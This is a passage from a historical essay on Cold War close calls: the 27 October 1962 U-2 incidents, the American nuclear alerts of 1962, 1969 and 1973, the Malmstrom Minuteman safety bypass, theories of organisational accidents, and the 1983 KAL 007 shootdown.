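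Both Orlov and Bouchard came to think that an accident had been more likely than a deliberate attack. Bouchard told Burr and Blanton in 2002 that torpedoes sometimes leave their tubes by accident, as one did on an American frigate in December 1983. The destroyers around B-59 could not have told such an accident from an attack, and the American carriers had nuclear depth charges on board.

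## Two U-2 flights on 27 October 1962

A few hours before American destroyers found B-59, Soviet missiles shot down Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2 over eastern Cuba, at about 11:20 a.m. Washington time. Some forty minutes later, Captain Charles Maultsby, who had taken off from Alaska for the North Pole in another U-2, flew into Soviet airspace by mistake. At the Pentagon, McNamara heard about Maultsby first, at 1:41 p.m., and at 2:03 an officer reported that Anderson was overdue.

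### Maultsby's flight

Maultsby flew for Strategic Air Command, and his mission that night was to collect air samples. Both superpowers were testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and the United States sent U-2s to the Pole to pick up radioactive particles from Soviet tests on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. According to ArcticToday's *When an off-course U-2 spy plane out of Alaska nearly triggered war*, an excerpt from a book by David Ramseur, pilots had already flown 42 of these missions from Eielson Air Force Base that month, but only six had found anything.

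Maultsby left Eielson at midnight (4 a.m. in Washington) on a flight that should have taken eight hours. A magnetic compass is useless near the Pole, so he had to navigate by the stars, and the northern lights made it hard to tell one star from another. When he thought he was over the Pole, he made the standard turn and flew in the direction he believed was home. A rescue plane waiting off the Alaskan coast fired flares, but he could not see them. Then he picked up a radio station playing balalaika music, which suggested he was near or over Soviet territory.

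He crossed the Soviet border at about noon, Washington time. Michael Dobbs, a *Washington Post* reporter, found charts of the route in American archives, and the National Security Archive (2008) published his reconstruction of what followed. Soviet fighters took off from a base on the Chukotka peninsula, opposite Alaska, and half an hour later more took off from a second base. Their pilots had orders to shoot him down, according to Ramseur, but the planes could climb only to about 60,000 feet, some 10,000 feet below him.

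Strategic Air Command knew where Maultsby was because its staff were listening to Soviet air-defense communications. They could not tell him his location because the eavesdropping was a closely guarded secret. Instead, navigators told him to turn left until he saw Orion's Belt off his right wingtip, which pointed him east. At 1:28 p.m. he shut down his engine with almost no fuel left. He glided for most of an hour and landed at Kotzebue, on the west coast of Alaska, at 2:25.

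Nobody at the White House or at the top of the Pentagon had thought about these flights. Maultsby's commander, Colonel John Des Portes, did not know he had flown to the North Pole until headquarters telephoned to ask what one of his planes was doing over Russia. By the time McNamara heard about Maultsby, a second U-2 was in the air on another sampling mission.

Nobody had sent any word about the sampling flights, so Kennedy misdiagnosed the problem when he responded to the news by saying, "There's always some sonofabitch who doesn't get the word." The closest instruction was in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram 6830 from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Certain Military Commands* (1962). The day before Kennedy's speech, the Chiefs told commanders to "avoid actions in other areas which may be considered provocative". A planner could have read that and seen nothing provocative in a flight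 to the Pole and back.

### The nuclear-armed F-102s

Two F-102 fighters took off from Galena, west of Fairbanks, to guide Maultsby home and keep the Soviet fighters out of American airspace. Earlier that week, crews at Galena had replaced the squadron's conventional missiles with nuclear Falcons. The Falcon's warhead yielded about a quarter of a kiloton, which according to Ramseur was enough to destroy everything within half a mile.

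The alert level that led to this change was DEFCON 3, though The National Interest's *A U-2 Spyplane Went Missing Over the North Pole* wrongly puts all American forces, including the F-102s, at DEFCON 2. In the same telegram that warned against provocation, the Chiefs ordered DEFCON 3 worldwide from the moment of Kennedy's speech. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Full Retaliatory Response* gives the time as 7 p.m. on 22 October. The F-102s belonged to Alaska's air defenses, and Ramseur puts their squadron at DEFCON 3. Strategic Air Command was at DEFCON 2 and stayed there until 21 November, according to Norris (2012), in *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle*. Maultsby flew for Strategic Air Command, which may explain the error.

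Nuclear missiles made some sense for the war the planners had in mind, in which the fighters would have met fleets of Soviet bombers. American war plans called for thousands of nuclear air-defense weapons. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) traces much of the danger to predelegation, or authorizing officers in advance to use such weapons. The missiles were absurd for escorting a lost plane. If the F-102 pilots had met the Soviet fighters over the Bering Strait, they would apparently have had no conventional missiles to fire.

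The Soviet fighters broke off without a fight. Kennedy may not have known about the F-102s' missiles. The Pentagon's 2 p.m. note to the White House, as the National Security Archive quotes it, mentions that both sides had sent up fighters but not what the American ones carried. The record of the ExComm's discussion that afternoon does not mention the F-102s.

The missiles are better evidence for Allison's Model II than the flight itself. Any pilot can get lost, and the routine contributed to Maultsby's error only by putting him in the air that night. The crews at Galena, by contrast, did exactly what the alert required, and as a result two pilots carried nuclear weapons toward Soviet aircraft on what was partly a rescue mission.

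### How the two governments handled it

McNamara was meeting the Joint Chiefs when LeMay learned of the missing plane. General David Burchinal claimed in 1975 that McNamara ran out shouting that this meant war and that the president must get on the hotline to Moscow, but there was no hotline until after the crisis. The Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* record McNamara saying that he must tell Rusk at once, leaving at 1:41 and returning five minutes later. He telephoned Kennedy at 1:45. Maultsby had crossed the border more than an hour and a half before that call and was now gliding toward Alaska, so neither man had much left to decide.

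McNamara recalled the second plane, canceled all U-2 sampling flights and ordered an investigation. The administration also grounded U-2s altogether for a time. (The official history of Maultsby's unit describes his mission as "100 per cent successful".)

That afternoon Rusk warned the ExComm that the Russians would probably make a loud fuss about the flight. Kennedy decided to keep quiet unless they did. Khrushchev raised it the next morning, in the message broadcast on Radio Moscow in which he agreed to dismantle the missiles. He asked whether the flight was a provocation, coming when "everything has been put into combat readiness", as quoted in Dobbs's HistoryNet article. He wrote that an intruding plane could easily be taken for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step."

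Khrushchev's complaint was fair, but neither Dobbs nor Ramseur reports that any Soviet commander mistook the U-2 for a bomber. Khrushchev also made the complaint in a letter that ended the confrontation. A sampling schedule had produced an intrusion that he called a possible provocation, but the flight doesn't show that he was close to acting on it.

### The shooting down of Anderson

Anderson's flight was part of the surveillance of Cuba that Kennedy and his advisers were following closely. The Soviet side was uncertain about who could order the air defenses to fire.

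The basic order came from the defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and the chief of the General Staff, Matvei Zakharov. *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces* (1962), dated 8 September, instructed General Issa Pliyev to keep foreign aircraft out of Cuban airspace. Pliyev himself was to activate the air defenses for combat, but the opening of the order reserved to the Soviet government any decision to use its forces in combat to repel aggression. A reconnaissance plane was plainly a foreign aircraft, but it was debatable whether photographing the island counted as aggression.

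Pliyev evidently thought he needed permission to shoot down American spy planes. His deputy, General Leonid Garbuz, later recalled that Pliyev had asked Malinovsky for it more than once and had received no answer. Moscow was much clearer about nuclear weapons. Less than two hours before Anderson's plane went down, Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, "categorically" confirmed that Pliyev could not use nuclear weapons without orders. The telegram does not mention anti-aircraft missiles.

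Garbuz's account appears in another National Security Archive posting (2008), which also draws on Dobbs's research. On the evening of 26 October, Castro visited the Soviet headquarters at El Chico. He expected an American attack and did not want it to go undetected. At his urging, the generals turned on the radars for their anti-aircraft missiles. The USS *Oxford*, an American listening ship, picked up the radar signals shortly after midnight. Strategic Air Command sent Anderson anyway. Three other U-2 missions planned for that day were canceled at the last moment, and it is unclear why his was not.

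That same night a Soviet unit had moved nuclear-armed cruise missiles to a position 15 miles from the American naval base at Guantánamo. Anderson entered Cuban airspace at about 10 a.m. Washington time and flew over the area. Garbuz was following the plane from El Chico with General Stepan Grechko, who commanded the anti-aircraft forces. "Our guest has been circling above us for more than an hour," Grechko said, according to a second HistoryNet article. Garbuz argued that the Americans had found the missile positions and that the information must not reach the Pentagon.

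Grechko tried several times to reach Pliyev, but an aide told him that the general was unavailable. Pliyev had kidney disease and may have been too ill to come to the telephone. There was no time to consult Moscow. Grechko thought briefly, then said they would take responsibility themselves. The order to fire went through a headquarters in Camagüey to a missile site near Banes, where the crew launched two missiles.

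An American RB-47 circling the island had picked up the kind of radar that guides such missiles to a target. Its crew could report this to Washington but had no radio link to warn Anderson. American eavesdroppers also knew that morning that the other U-2 pilot was in danger, but secrecy kept them from telling him what they had heard.

Garbuz shared in the decision he was describing, and he may have remembered both generals too favorably. But Malinovsky (1962) gave the same motive in a report to Khrushchev the next morning, *Note, R. Malinovsky to Comrade N.S. Khruschev*, explaining that Soviet forces had shot the plane down to keep its photographs from the Americans. He did not say who had given the order or criticize it.

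That afternoon, Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, told Pliyev that "you were too hasty", because an agreement to avert an attack on Cuba had been emerging. In the same message he ordered Pliyev to begin dismantling the medium-range missiles. By 6:30 p.m. Malinovsky (1962) had also forbidden him to use the S-75, the type of missile that had hit Anderson, or to send up fighters. Raymond Garthoff, who translated a version of the report for Ivanov and Malinovsky (1962), *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev*, noted that Russian sources considered the rebuke mild. According to Garbuz, Pliyev was the one general who had not taken part in the decision.

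The shootdown comes close to meeting Bouchard's test for decoupling. Communications had failed and the plane was about to leave, so at least two of his causes were present. Malinovsky, the defense minister, put his view in writing within about a day, which is much better evidence of what the leaders would have wanted than most cases offer. It is doubtful whether Moscow would have refused if Grechko had got through. Malinovsky objected to the timing, but he knew about the negotiations when he wrote, while the generals in El Chico expected an invasion and had a new military secret to protect.

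### The reply that Kennedy held back

On 23 October, four days before the flights, Kennedy approved a plan for any incident involving a U-2 over Cuba, according to the JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962). If hostile action was clearly the cause, his advisers were expected to recommend an immediate attack on the surface-to-air missile site most likely to be responsible. Kennedy would make the decision himself unless he was unavailable, in which case McNamara could make it if the evidence of hostile Cuban action was very clear. If attacks on the planes continued after that, the United States would probably put all the anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba out of action.

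Taylor reported at the same meeting that eight attack aircraft were on alert and could destroy such sites within two hours. CIA director John McCone recorded this in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council*.

The civilians' plan called for force sooner than the one the Joint Chiefs had discussed that morning. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JSC meetings, October 23*, the Chiefs agreed that if they lost one U-2, they would keep flying one or two missions a day. Only after a second loss would they consider whether the loss rate was acceptable, and attack all the sites if it was not. Taylor came back from the White House with different guidance, which the Chiefs forwarded to the Atlantic command.

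On the afternoon of the 27th, the ExComm at first knew only that a plane was overdue and that gunners had fired on others. Taylor later read out a report that the wreckage was on the ground and the pilot was dead. He recommended attacking the site the next day, much as the plan had foreseen. McNamara went further, according to the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). With Cuban guns firing at reconnaissance planes, he thought a limited air strike was now impossible and an invasion "almost inevitable".

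Llewellyn Thompson, the adviser on Soviet affairs, had warned against drawing conclusions from a plane being shot at. This was good advice, since Moscow had not ordered the attack. The CIA's *The Crisis USSR/Cuba* judged that a missile had probably brought Anderson down, but did not rule out that he had passed out from lack of oxygen.

Kennedy put off the decision and ordered the next day's flights to go without fighter escort. According to Bundy's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962), the response would depend on whether those flights met opposition, and on replies from Khrushchev and from U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, who was relaying messages between the two sides. At 9 p.m. Kennedy was still waiting, but he was now considering a larger response. If gunners fired on the planes again and U Thant's talks had produced an answer, he thought the United States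 should take out the anti-aircraft sites generally (JFK Library, *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee*, 1962). He also declined to approve a draft message to Khrushchev about the lost plane.

Some of the generals, like the president, were against a small reprisal. When Taylor asked the Chiefs that evening whether to destroy a missile site, LeMay answered that "we have little to gain and a lot to lose." General Earle Wheeler, the Army chief of staff, agreed and worried that Khrushchev might fire one of his missiles in return. Taylor objected that on the 23rd they had all recommended retaliation, though according to a comment in the notes, he misremembered. The Chiefs still wanted a full-scale air strike on Cuba by Monday the 29th, followed by an invasion. A small reprisal would have invited retaliation without destroying the missiles they cared about.

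Kennedy held off on the reprisal but kept the plan. That evening his brother Robert told Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, about the lost plane. According to Dobrynin (1962), *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, Robert Kennedy said that the military was demanding permission to answer fire with fire and that the government would have to agree. So the reprisal was useful as a threat without being carried out. It is less certain how much the shootdown hurried the Americans. Bundy and Blight (1987), in *October 27, 1962*, published transcripts of the day's tapes, and Blight pointed out that the advisers already felt short of time, mostly for diplomatic reasons, before they heard about Anderson.

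Khrushchev made his announcement the next morning, before Kennedy had to choose. On 8 November, with American planes still flying over Cuba, the ExComm received a revised plan for responding to the loss of a surveillance aircraft. The White House's *Memorandum for the NSC Executive Committee* (1962) includes the option of sending Khrushchev a message and delaying the attack until he answered.

### Different failures of control

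The two incidents needed different remedies. Someone at the Pentagon with a list of routine flights near the Soviet Union could have kept Maultsby on the ground. Such a list would not have helped in El Chico, where everyone knew what the air defenses were for and two generals made a deliberate choice without an answer to Pliyev's question.

Both governments easily brought their forces into line once they noticed the problem. McNamara stopped the sampling flights and Malinovsky stopped the anti-aircraft missile fire, each with a simple order, though neither had been paying attention to these operations before. Kennedy also held back the reprisal, although it had been prepared and his chief military adviser was recommending it. These decisions count against Allison's view that leaders can disturb large organizations but not control them. They better fit Krasner's argument that presidents get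 their way on matters to which they pay attention.

Keeping authority at the top is not always safest, though. Grechko also tried to refer his decision upward but could not reach anyone. Kennedy had named a substitute to act in his absence and set a condition for him to meet, whereas the September order to Pliyev names no one to take Pliyev's place. Kennedy also had more time than Grechko. The missile site at Banes would still be there on Sunday or Monday, but Anderson had already turned back toward Florida with his film.

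## The American nuclear alerts of 1962 and 1973

The alert that put nuclear missiles on the F-102s in Alaska changed far more at Strategic Air Command. According to an official history by the command (1991), its planners feared that a surprise attack would destroy the aircraft on the ground, so they kept part of the force permanently loaded and ready to take off within fifteen minutes. From July 1961, this was half of all bombers and tankers. In October 1962, the command extended these preparations to almost everything it had.

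### What the 1962 alert set in motion

Officers canceled leave, recalled people to duty and staffed their command posts around the clock. Crews loaded nuclear weapons onto every bomber, as the emergency war plan required. Scattering the B-47s gave Soviet planners more targets to hit and got the aircraft into the air faster.

Some B-52s were already flying with nuclear weapons before the Cuban missile crisis, as "airborne indoctrination training". *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* (Toton and Scouras, 2019), which relies mainly on the political scientist Scott Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, reports that these flights increased from 12 a day to 66 on 22 October. Each bomber carried three or four thermonuclear bombs. The bombers circled over the Mediterranean or near Greenland, or flew around North America by way of the Arctic and Alaska. Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts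 Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* reports that by 24 October, Strategic Air Command had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready, with 65 armed bombers in the air at any moment.

According to the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021), Canadian officials feared in 1959 that nuclear-armed American bombers crossing their country might set off a war. On 23 August 1962 a B-52 crew made a navigation error over Alaska and flew about 1,300 miles on the wrong course. The bomber was within 300 miles of Soviet airspace when a ground controller noticed. This happened on the peacetime schedule, two months before the missile crisis, although Toton and Scouras count it among the crisis's incidents. The alert during the crisis meant that more than five times as many flights could go wrong in the same way.

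An alert also changes nuclear crews' main aim. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, distinguished negative control, which prevents anyone from using a weapon without authority, from positive control, which ensures that forces will carry out an authorized order. Negative control comes first in peacetime, but commanders move toward positive control in a crisis because they worry more that an enemy strike will cut them off. Steinbruner thought that nobody could fully predict the effects of this shift, because so many of the adjustments happen locally.

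Some of these preparations continued after the crisis had eased. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. In *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963*, Hallsell (2021) counts 186 American missiles on alert by 3 November, up from 145 on 24 October.

### General Power's uncoded message

On 24 October 1962, as Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2, its commander, General Thomas Power, addressed his subordinates by radio in plain language instead of the code normally used for orders about nuclear readiness. President Kennedy had approved the higher alert level but not the uncoded message. Raymond Garthoff, who worked at the State Department during the crisis, later wrote that Power had sent it on his own initiative, without the knowledge of Kennedy's advisers.

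Power probably wanted Moscow to hear his message. He had long believed that the best way to deter the Soviet Union was to describe his command's readiness "in precise and deadly terms", according to Strategic Air Command, and he resented Washington's limits on what he could say. Soviet listening posts would have had little trouble understanding an uncoded broadcast. It is much harder to show that the message influenced Soviet leaders, who could also see the alert itself.

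### The test launch from Vandenberg

Crews at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California test-fired long-range missiles across the Pacific toward Kwajalein Atoll. Under an agreement of 24 October that Hallsell describes, Strategic Air Command would take over any test missile capable of emergency combat use once the alert reached DEFCON 2. Air Force crews had already begun preparing the missiles at DEFCON 3, and by 30 October nine carried nuclear warheads.

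A tenth missile, an Atlas, was due for a test flight that week. Sagan wrote, in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2010), that its crew left the test nose cone on. They launched it on schedule at 4 a.m. on 26 October. Local commanders knew about the launch, but according to Toton and Scouras, officials in Washington did not.

Nobody has shown that the Soviet Union noticed the Atlas launch. Toton and Scouras point out that the Soviets had no satellites that could have detected it, but they think observers near the base might have seen it. They call the launch a high-risk close call, which seems too strong. To cause a panic, an observer would have had to know about the warheads, see the launch and get word to Moscow within about half an hour, before it became obvious that no missile was coming.

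### The Minutemen at Malmstrom

The Minuteman was a new missile that crews could fire from underground silos almost immediately. Contractors had built the first ten silos and one control center at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana but had not finished testing them. After Kennedy's speech on 22 October, Power asked the wing commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, whether he could get the ten missiles ready and find a way to launch them.

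Andrus had to get around a safety rule. The designers had required launch commands from two separate control centers so that one crew could not start a nuclear war. Malmstrom had only one center, so his airmen took the essential part of a second center's launch equipment and wired it into the first. Two crews in the same room could then launch by turning four keys together. The first missile went on alert on the afternoon of 27 October, and all ten were ready five days later.

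The command also ordered an urgent technical review of the risk of an accidental launch, Hallsell writes. The missiles passed, but crews still closed the heavy silo lids, locked them by hand and disconnected the explosive charges that would blow them open. A missile that fired by accident would then have exploded in its silo. Before a deliberate launch, a maintenance crew would have had to reconnect the charges and drive away as fast as it could. Andrus later said that being 99 percent sure was "not good enough" when a mistake could start a world war.

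Sagan's account is more alarming. Connor's *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* reported that, before his book came out, Sagan told a conference that officers had "jerry-rigged" the missiles so they could launch them immediately, without authorization from Washington. He also said that someone had altered the evidence before a later investigation to keep higher authorities from finding out. Hallsell, the wing's official historian, does not mention an investigation and treats the episode as a feat of ingenuity.

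In both accounts, the change removed an independent check. They differ on how quickly a crew could have used its new power, and the locked lids suggest "immediately" is an exaggeration. If Hallsell is right, Andrus was carrying out a request from the head of Strategic Air Command, so this was not a few officers acting alone. Hallsell reports no sign that the Soviet Union knew about the wiring, which was indoors and underground.

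### DEFCON 3 in October 1973

Eleven years later, American officials raised the alert level mainly to send the Soviet Union a message. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. By 24 October a ceasefire was failing and Israeli troops had surrounded an Egyptian army near the Suez Canal. That evening the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Nixon proposing that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together. He warned that if the United States refused, the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone.

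*The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, the official account by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, describes how seven officials met at the White House without President Nixon, who was distraught over Watergate and had gone to bed. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state and national security adviser, led the meeting. He and the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, feared that Brezhnev thought Nixon was too weak to respond. At 11:41 p.m. Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ordered DEFCON 3 worldwide.

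Strategic Air Command readied more than a thousand aircraft, and missile crews went to a higher state of readiness. Commanders canceled leave and training. In case Soviet leaders did not notice these measures, the officials also sent two more aircraft carriers toward the eastern Mediterranean, alerted the 82nd Airborne Division and recalled B-52s from Guam.

Much of this activity had little to do with the message. According to Strategic Air Command's *Chronology Middle East Crisis* (1973), the first B-52s left Guam about twelve hours after the order arrived. By then it was early afternoon on the 25th in Washington, and the crisis was nearly over. The command also ordered controllers to Vandenberg and warhead maintenance teams to a base whose name is redacted, but canceled both orders that evening. It may have been starting to arm test missiles, as it had in 1962.

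At 4:48 p.m., workmen repairing an alarm at the softball field of the bomber base at Kincheloe, Michigan, accidentally set off another alarm. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines before the command post called them back.

Kissinger had wanted to hide the alert from the American public, and Moorer told him it was possible. Schlesinger looked at Moorer "in amazement". Many of the people in air defense were reservists, whose families would know when they were called to base. Kissinger learned from the radio the next morning that the alert was public. Steinbruner thought the attempt at secrecy showed how little the officials knew about what they were ordering.

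Soviet leaders detected the alert at once. The threat in Brezhnev's letter had been a bluff, and they had no serious plans to send troops. They had only a vague idea of Watergate, so Kissinger was wrong to think they were testing a weakened president. Some members of the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, wanted to mobilize in response. Brezhnev refused and said of Nixon, "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first."

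Kissinger told Schlesinger that the 1973 alert had worked, but the OSD Historical Office's evidence indicates that the Soviet Union was not going to intervene anyway. The alert was still risky, because Brezhnev's colleagues show that a different Soviet leader might have responded with an alert of his own.

### Nixon's secret alert of 1969

An alert could stay secret if officials avoided the formal system. For most of October 1969, American forces carried out a worldwide nuclear alert that Nixon meant as a threat. He hoped Soviet leaders would worry about what he might do in Vietnam and press North Vietnam to make concessions. According to the National Security Archive's *The Movement and the "Madman"* (2023), the instructions called for actions that Soviet forces could detect but would not find threatening. The DEFCON level did not change. Bombers stopped training flights so that more could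 stand ready, destroyers followed Soviet merchant ships, and at the end of the month armed B-52s flew over the Arctic.

Strategic Air Command was not told the purpose of the alert, though its officers guessed that it concerned Vietnam. The plan also conflicted with High Heels, a long-scheduled exercise in which commanders around the world practiced for nuclear war. Intelligence officials feared that the Soviets would intercept a practice message about using nuclear weapons and connect it with the real movements of bombers and ships. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger would not agree, so Laird limited High Heels to officials in Washington.

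No Soviet evidence has emerged that anyone in Moscow understood the signal, and it did not change Soviet policy on Vietnam. Sagan and Suri (2003) concluded in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* that the operation was ineffective and dangerous. Nixon kept the alert quiet, which avoided the publicity that the 1973 alert received but made his message much harder to understand.

### Normal accidents and reliable organizations

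Sagan first worked out the general problem in *Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (1985), which argued that an alert is hard to control because leaders order it for one purpose and thousands of units then act on it in ways that can affect each other and the adversary.

*The Limits of Safety* drew on normal accident theory to explain why this happens. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory in a 1984 book about nuclear power plants and other hazardous technologies. He argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in any system whose parts interact in ways its operators cannot foresee and where a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. He called the second feature tight coupling, by which he meant coupling between the parts of one system rather than between two opposing forces. Careful work on each part does not remove the danger, because the trouble comes from how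 the parts combine.

Vandenberg fits this theory well. Arming test missiles made sense in a crisis, and keeping to a test schedule made sense in ordinary times, but doing both at the same base in the same week was dangerous. Safety measures can also combine badly. On 28 October 1962 the North American air defense command received a report that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Sagan found that a radar operator had put a test tape into the warning system, and that the command realized this only when nothing exploded.

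High-reliability theory starts from the opposite observation, that some organizations do dangerous work for years and hardly ever fail. Its proponents studied cases such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They credit leaders who put safety first, backups for people and equipment, constant training, and a habit of learning from mistakes.

The alerts offer considerable support for this view. If Strategic Air Command flew 66 flights a day until 20 November 1962, when it says it returned to its normal posture, its crews completed more than 1,900 missions carrying thermonuclear bombs. Thousands of other crews handled weapons under great strain, and none fired or dropped one. Although the Air Force was judging itself when its official study called its response to the crisis "outstanding", its record was impressive.

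Sagan compared the two theories and found that the history of American nuclear weapons fit Perrow's better. He had chosen a hard test for Perrow's theory, since few organizations had spent more on safety or had a better record. He also stressed that organizations have reasons to hide their mistakes, which makes it harder to learn from them. If evidence at Malmstrom was altered to hide a bypassed safeguard, as he claimed, the force could not learn from that mistake.

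### Why near misses can support either view

A near miss can seem to support the theory of normal accidents, because something went wrong, or high reliability theory, because it did not end in disaster. The number of reported incidents does not show which view is right, since a long list may come from a careless organization or from one that reports its errors honestly.

The lack of a nuclear explosion tells less than it seems to. Suppose that a crisis produces five near misses, each with the same independent chance *p* of leading to nuclear use. The probability that all five end harmlessly is (1 − *p*)^5:

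| Chance that one near miss leads to nuclear use | Probability that all five end harmlessly |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 95 percent |
| 10 percent | 59 percent |
| 30 percent | 17 percent |

A peaceful ending is only about 1.6 times as likely with a 1 percent risk as with a 10 percent risk. Although the two risks differ tenfold, a peaceful ending should hardly move anyone who began with a firm opinion. Toton and Scouras acknowledge that nobody has estimated the real chances for the cases they describe.

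Looking at what stopped each incident is more useful. The command post at Kincheloe caught the error there, and a ground controller caught the lost B-52 in August 1962. In 1969 officials noticed the clash with High Heels beforehand and reduced the exercise. These cases favor high-reliability theory because people found and corrected the errors in time. The false report about Tampa is more worrying because the command learned it was false when no explosion occurred. At Vandenberg no safeguard worked. The missile flew as planned, and the launch was harmless only because Soviet leaders either did not hear about it or did not take it for an attack.

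## Peacetime reconnaissance flights and air defenses, 1960 to 2026

Nuclear alerts are rare, but reconnaissance aircraft fly near other countries' borders almost every day, and air-defense crews go up to meet them. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 deep inside its territory and captured the pilot, Francis Gary Powers. The incident wrecked a four-power summit. Most losses had smaller consequences. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001), hostile forces shot down more than 40 American reconnaissance aircraft between 1945 and 1977, and the U.S. government mostly accepted these losses as part of gathering intelligence.

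### How an interception works

Many reconnaissance aircraft carry receivers that record radar signals and radio traffic. A radar emits no signals while it is switched off, so a flight collects more when the defenders react to it than when they ignore it. The recordings show how an air-defense system is changing in peacetime, and the defenders know that the same recordings would help an enemy defeat it in a war.

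Any aircraft may fly over the sea more than 12 nautical miles from a coast. At 800 kilometers an hour, it can cross that 12-mile belt in about 100 seconds, so defenders have to start work long before it reaches the border. Their drill has five steps, and each can go wrong:

1. A radar station detects an aircraft and plotters draw its track. Where radar coverage has gaps, the plotters guess.
2. Controllers try to identify the aircraft from flight plans, its behavior and an electronic query. A provisional label can harden into a fact as one headquarters passes it to the next.
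3. A fighter goes up to look. The pilot may see very little at night, or may fly dangerously close.
4. A commander decides whether to warn the aircraft, force it to land or fire. If it is about to leave, taking time to make sure means letting it go.
5. A controller passes the decision to the pilot, who may understand it differently.

### Korean Air Lines 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a Boeing 747 flying from Alaska to Seoul, and killed all 269 people aboard. The crew had failed to notice that the autopilot was holding a constant compass heading instead of following the planned route. The airliner was 60 nautical miles off course at one checkpoint and 100 at the next, according to *In 1983, the Soviets Shot Down a Passenger Plane* (2026). It then crossed the Kamchatka peninsula and the island of Sakhalin, both Soviet territory.

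In 1993, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, reconstructed the Soviet side of the events after Russia released the tapes of its air-defense commands. That night an American RC-135, a four-engine reconnaissance plane, was orbiting northeast of Kamchatka, as others had before it. The airliner passed south of it at about 16:00 Greenwich time. Soviet officers saw an aircraft coming from that direction and assumed it was the RC-135.

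The plotters on Kamchatka lost radar contact with the airliner at 16:37. For the next four minutes they kept drawing its track, curving it to the south because earlier intruders had turned that way. Controllers sent fighters east to follow the assumed turn. When radar found the aircraft again at 16:46, it was still flying steadily southwest, and the fighters never caught up. The plotters had used something very like Allison's rule of forecasting tomorrow's behavior from today's, and as a result they lost their best chance of a closer look at the aircraft.

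The plot on Kamchatka had shown "one unidentified aircraft". At 17:27 the general commanding in the Sakhalin area heard that an RC-135 was on its way. ICAO notes that this identification was still provisional, but Sakhalin's own plots soon carried the code for a military aircraft. At 17:53 an order went out to destroy the target if it crossed the border. Aircraft from a large American naval exercise had recently flown over Soviet military installations, so the officers had some reason to suspect another military intrusion.

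Soviet officers did a poor job of checking whether the aircraft was an RC-135 reconnaissance plane. According to the transcript published by ICAO, General Anatoly Kornukov told a controller that four jet trails would mean an RC-135, but a 747 also has four engines. At 18:12 the fighter sent an electronic query through the Soviet identification system, which a Korean airliner could not answer. At 18:17, just after the aircraft entered Sakhalin's airspace, an officer suggested that it might be a passenger plane. Somebody replied that it couldn't be one if it had no lights.

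A minute later the fighter pilot reported that the airliner's lights were on. Ground control told him to flash his own lights, force the aircraft to land and fire a warning burst. Nobody radioed the airliner, even on the international distress frequency. ICAO heard conflicting accounts of the warning shots. The pilot said that his cannon had no tracer rounds, which glow in flight, while the Russian defense ministry said that crews routinely loaded them. Nothing on the cockpit recording suggests that the Korean crew noticed the fighter or any warning. They were chatting, and at 18:20 they began climbing to a higher cruising altitude. The Soviet officers mistook the climb for evasive action. It also left the fighter ahead of the airliner, where it could not shoot.

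By then the airliner was about to leave Soviet airspace. The command again ordered its destruction at 18:22, and the first missile exploded four minutes later. ICAO found that time had become the most important consideration and that the officers had not made exhaustive efforts to identify the aircraft, although some apparently still had doubts.

The Aviationist's *Airspace violations* (2011) quotes a 1991 interview in which the pilot, Gennady Osipovich, said that he saw two rows of windows and knew the plane was a Boeing, but did not tell his controllers because "they did not ask me." His memory is not entirely reliable. He put his takeoff 18 minutes later than the tapes show, and at 18:08 he had reported that it was too dark to identify the type of plane, though he may have seen more once he got closer.

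Soviet air-defense officers made the decision under a standing rule about the border. The rule restrained them at first. At 18:09 a controller was ordered to destroy the aircraft, then immediately told to wait because it was still over the high seas. Once the airliner crossed the border, the same rule favored firing. This is good evidence for the organizational-process account, but an important qualification is that the Soviet forces also broke the international standards for intercepting civilian aircraft. Nobody tried to contact the airliner by radio, as those standards required.

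In the aftermath, the two governments limited their dispute to words. NSA's *KAL-007* (1997), an article by a historian at the American eavesdropping agency, calls the dispute a propaganda war that the Reagan administration won. Within about two months, Soviet searchers recovered the airliner's flight recorders, which would have supported the American version of events. Moscow hid them until 1992.

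### The collision off Hainan

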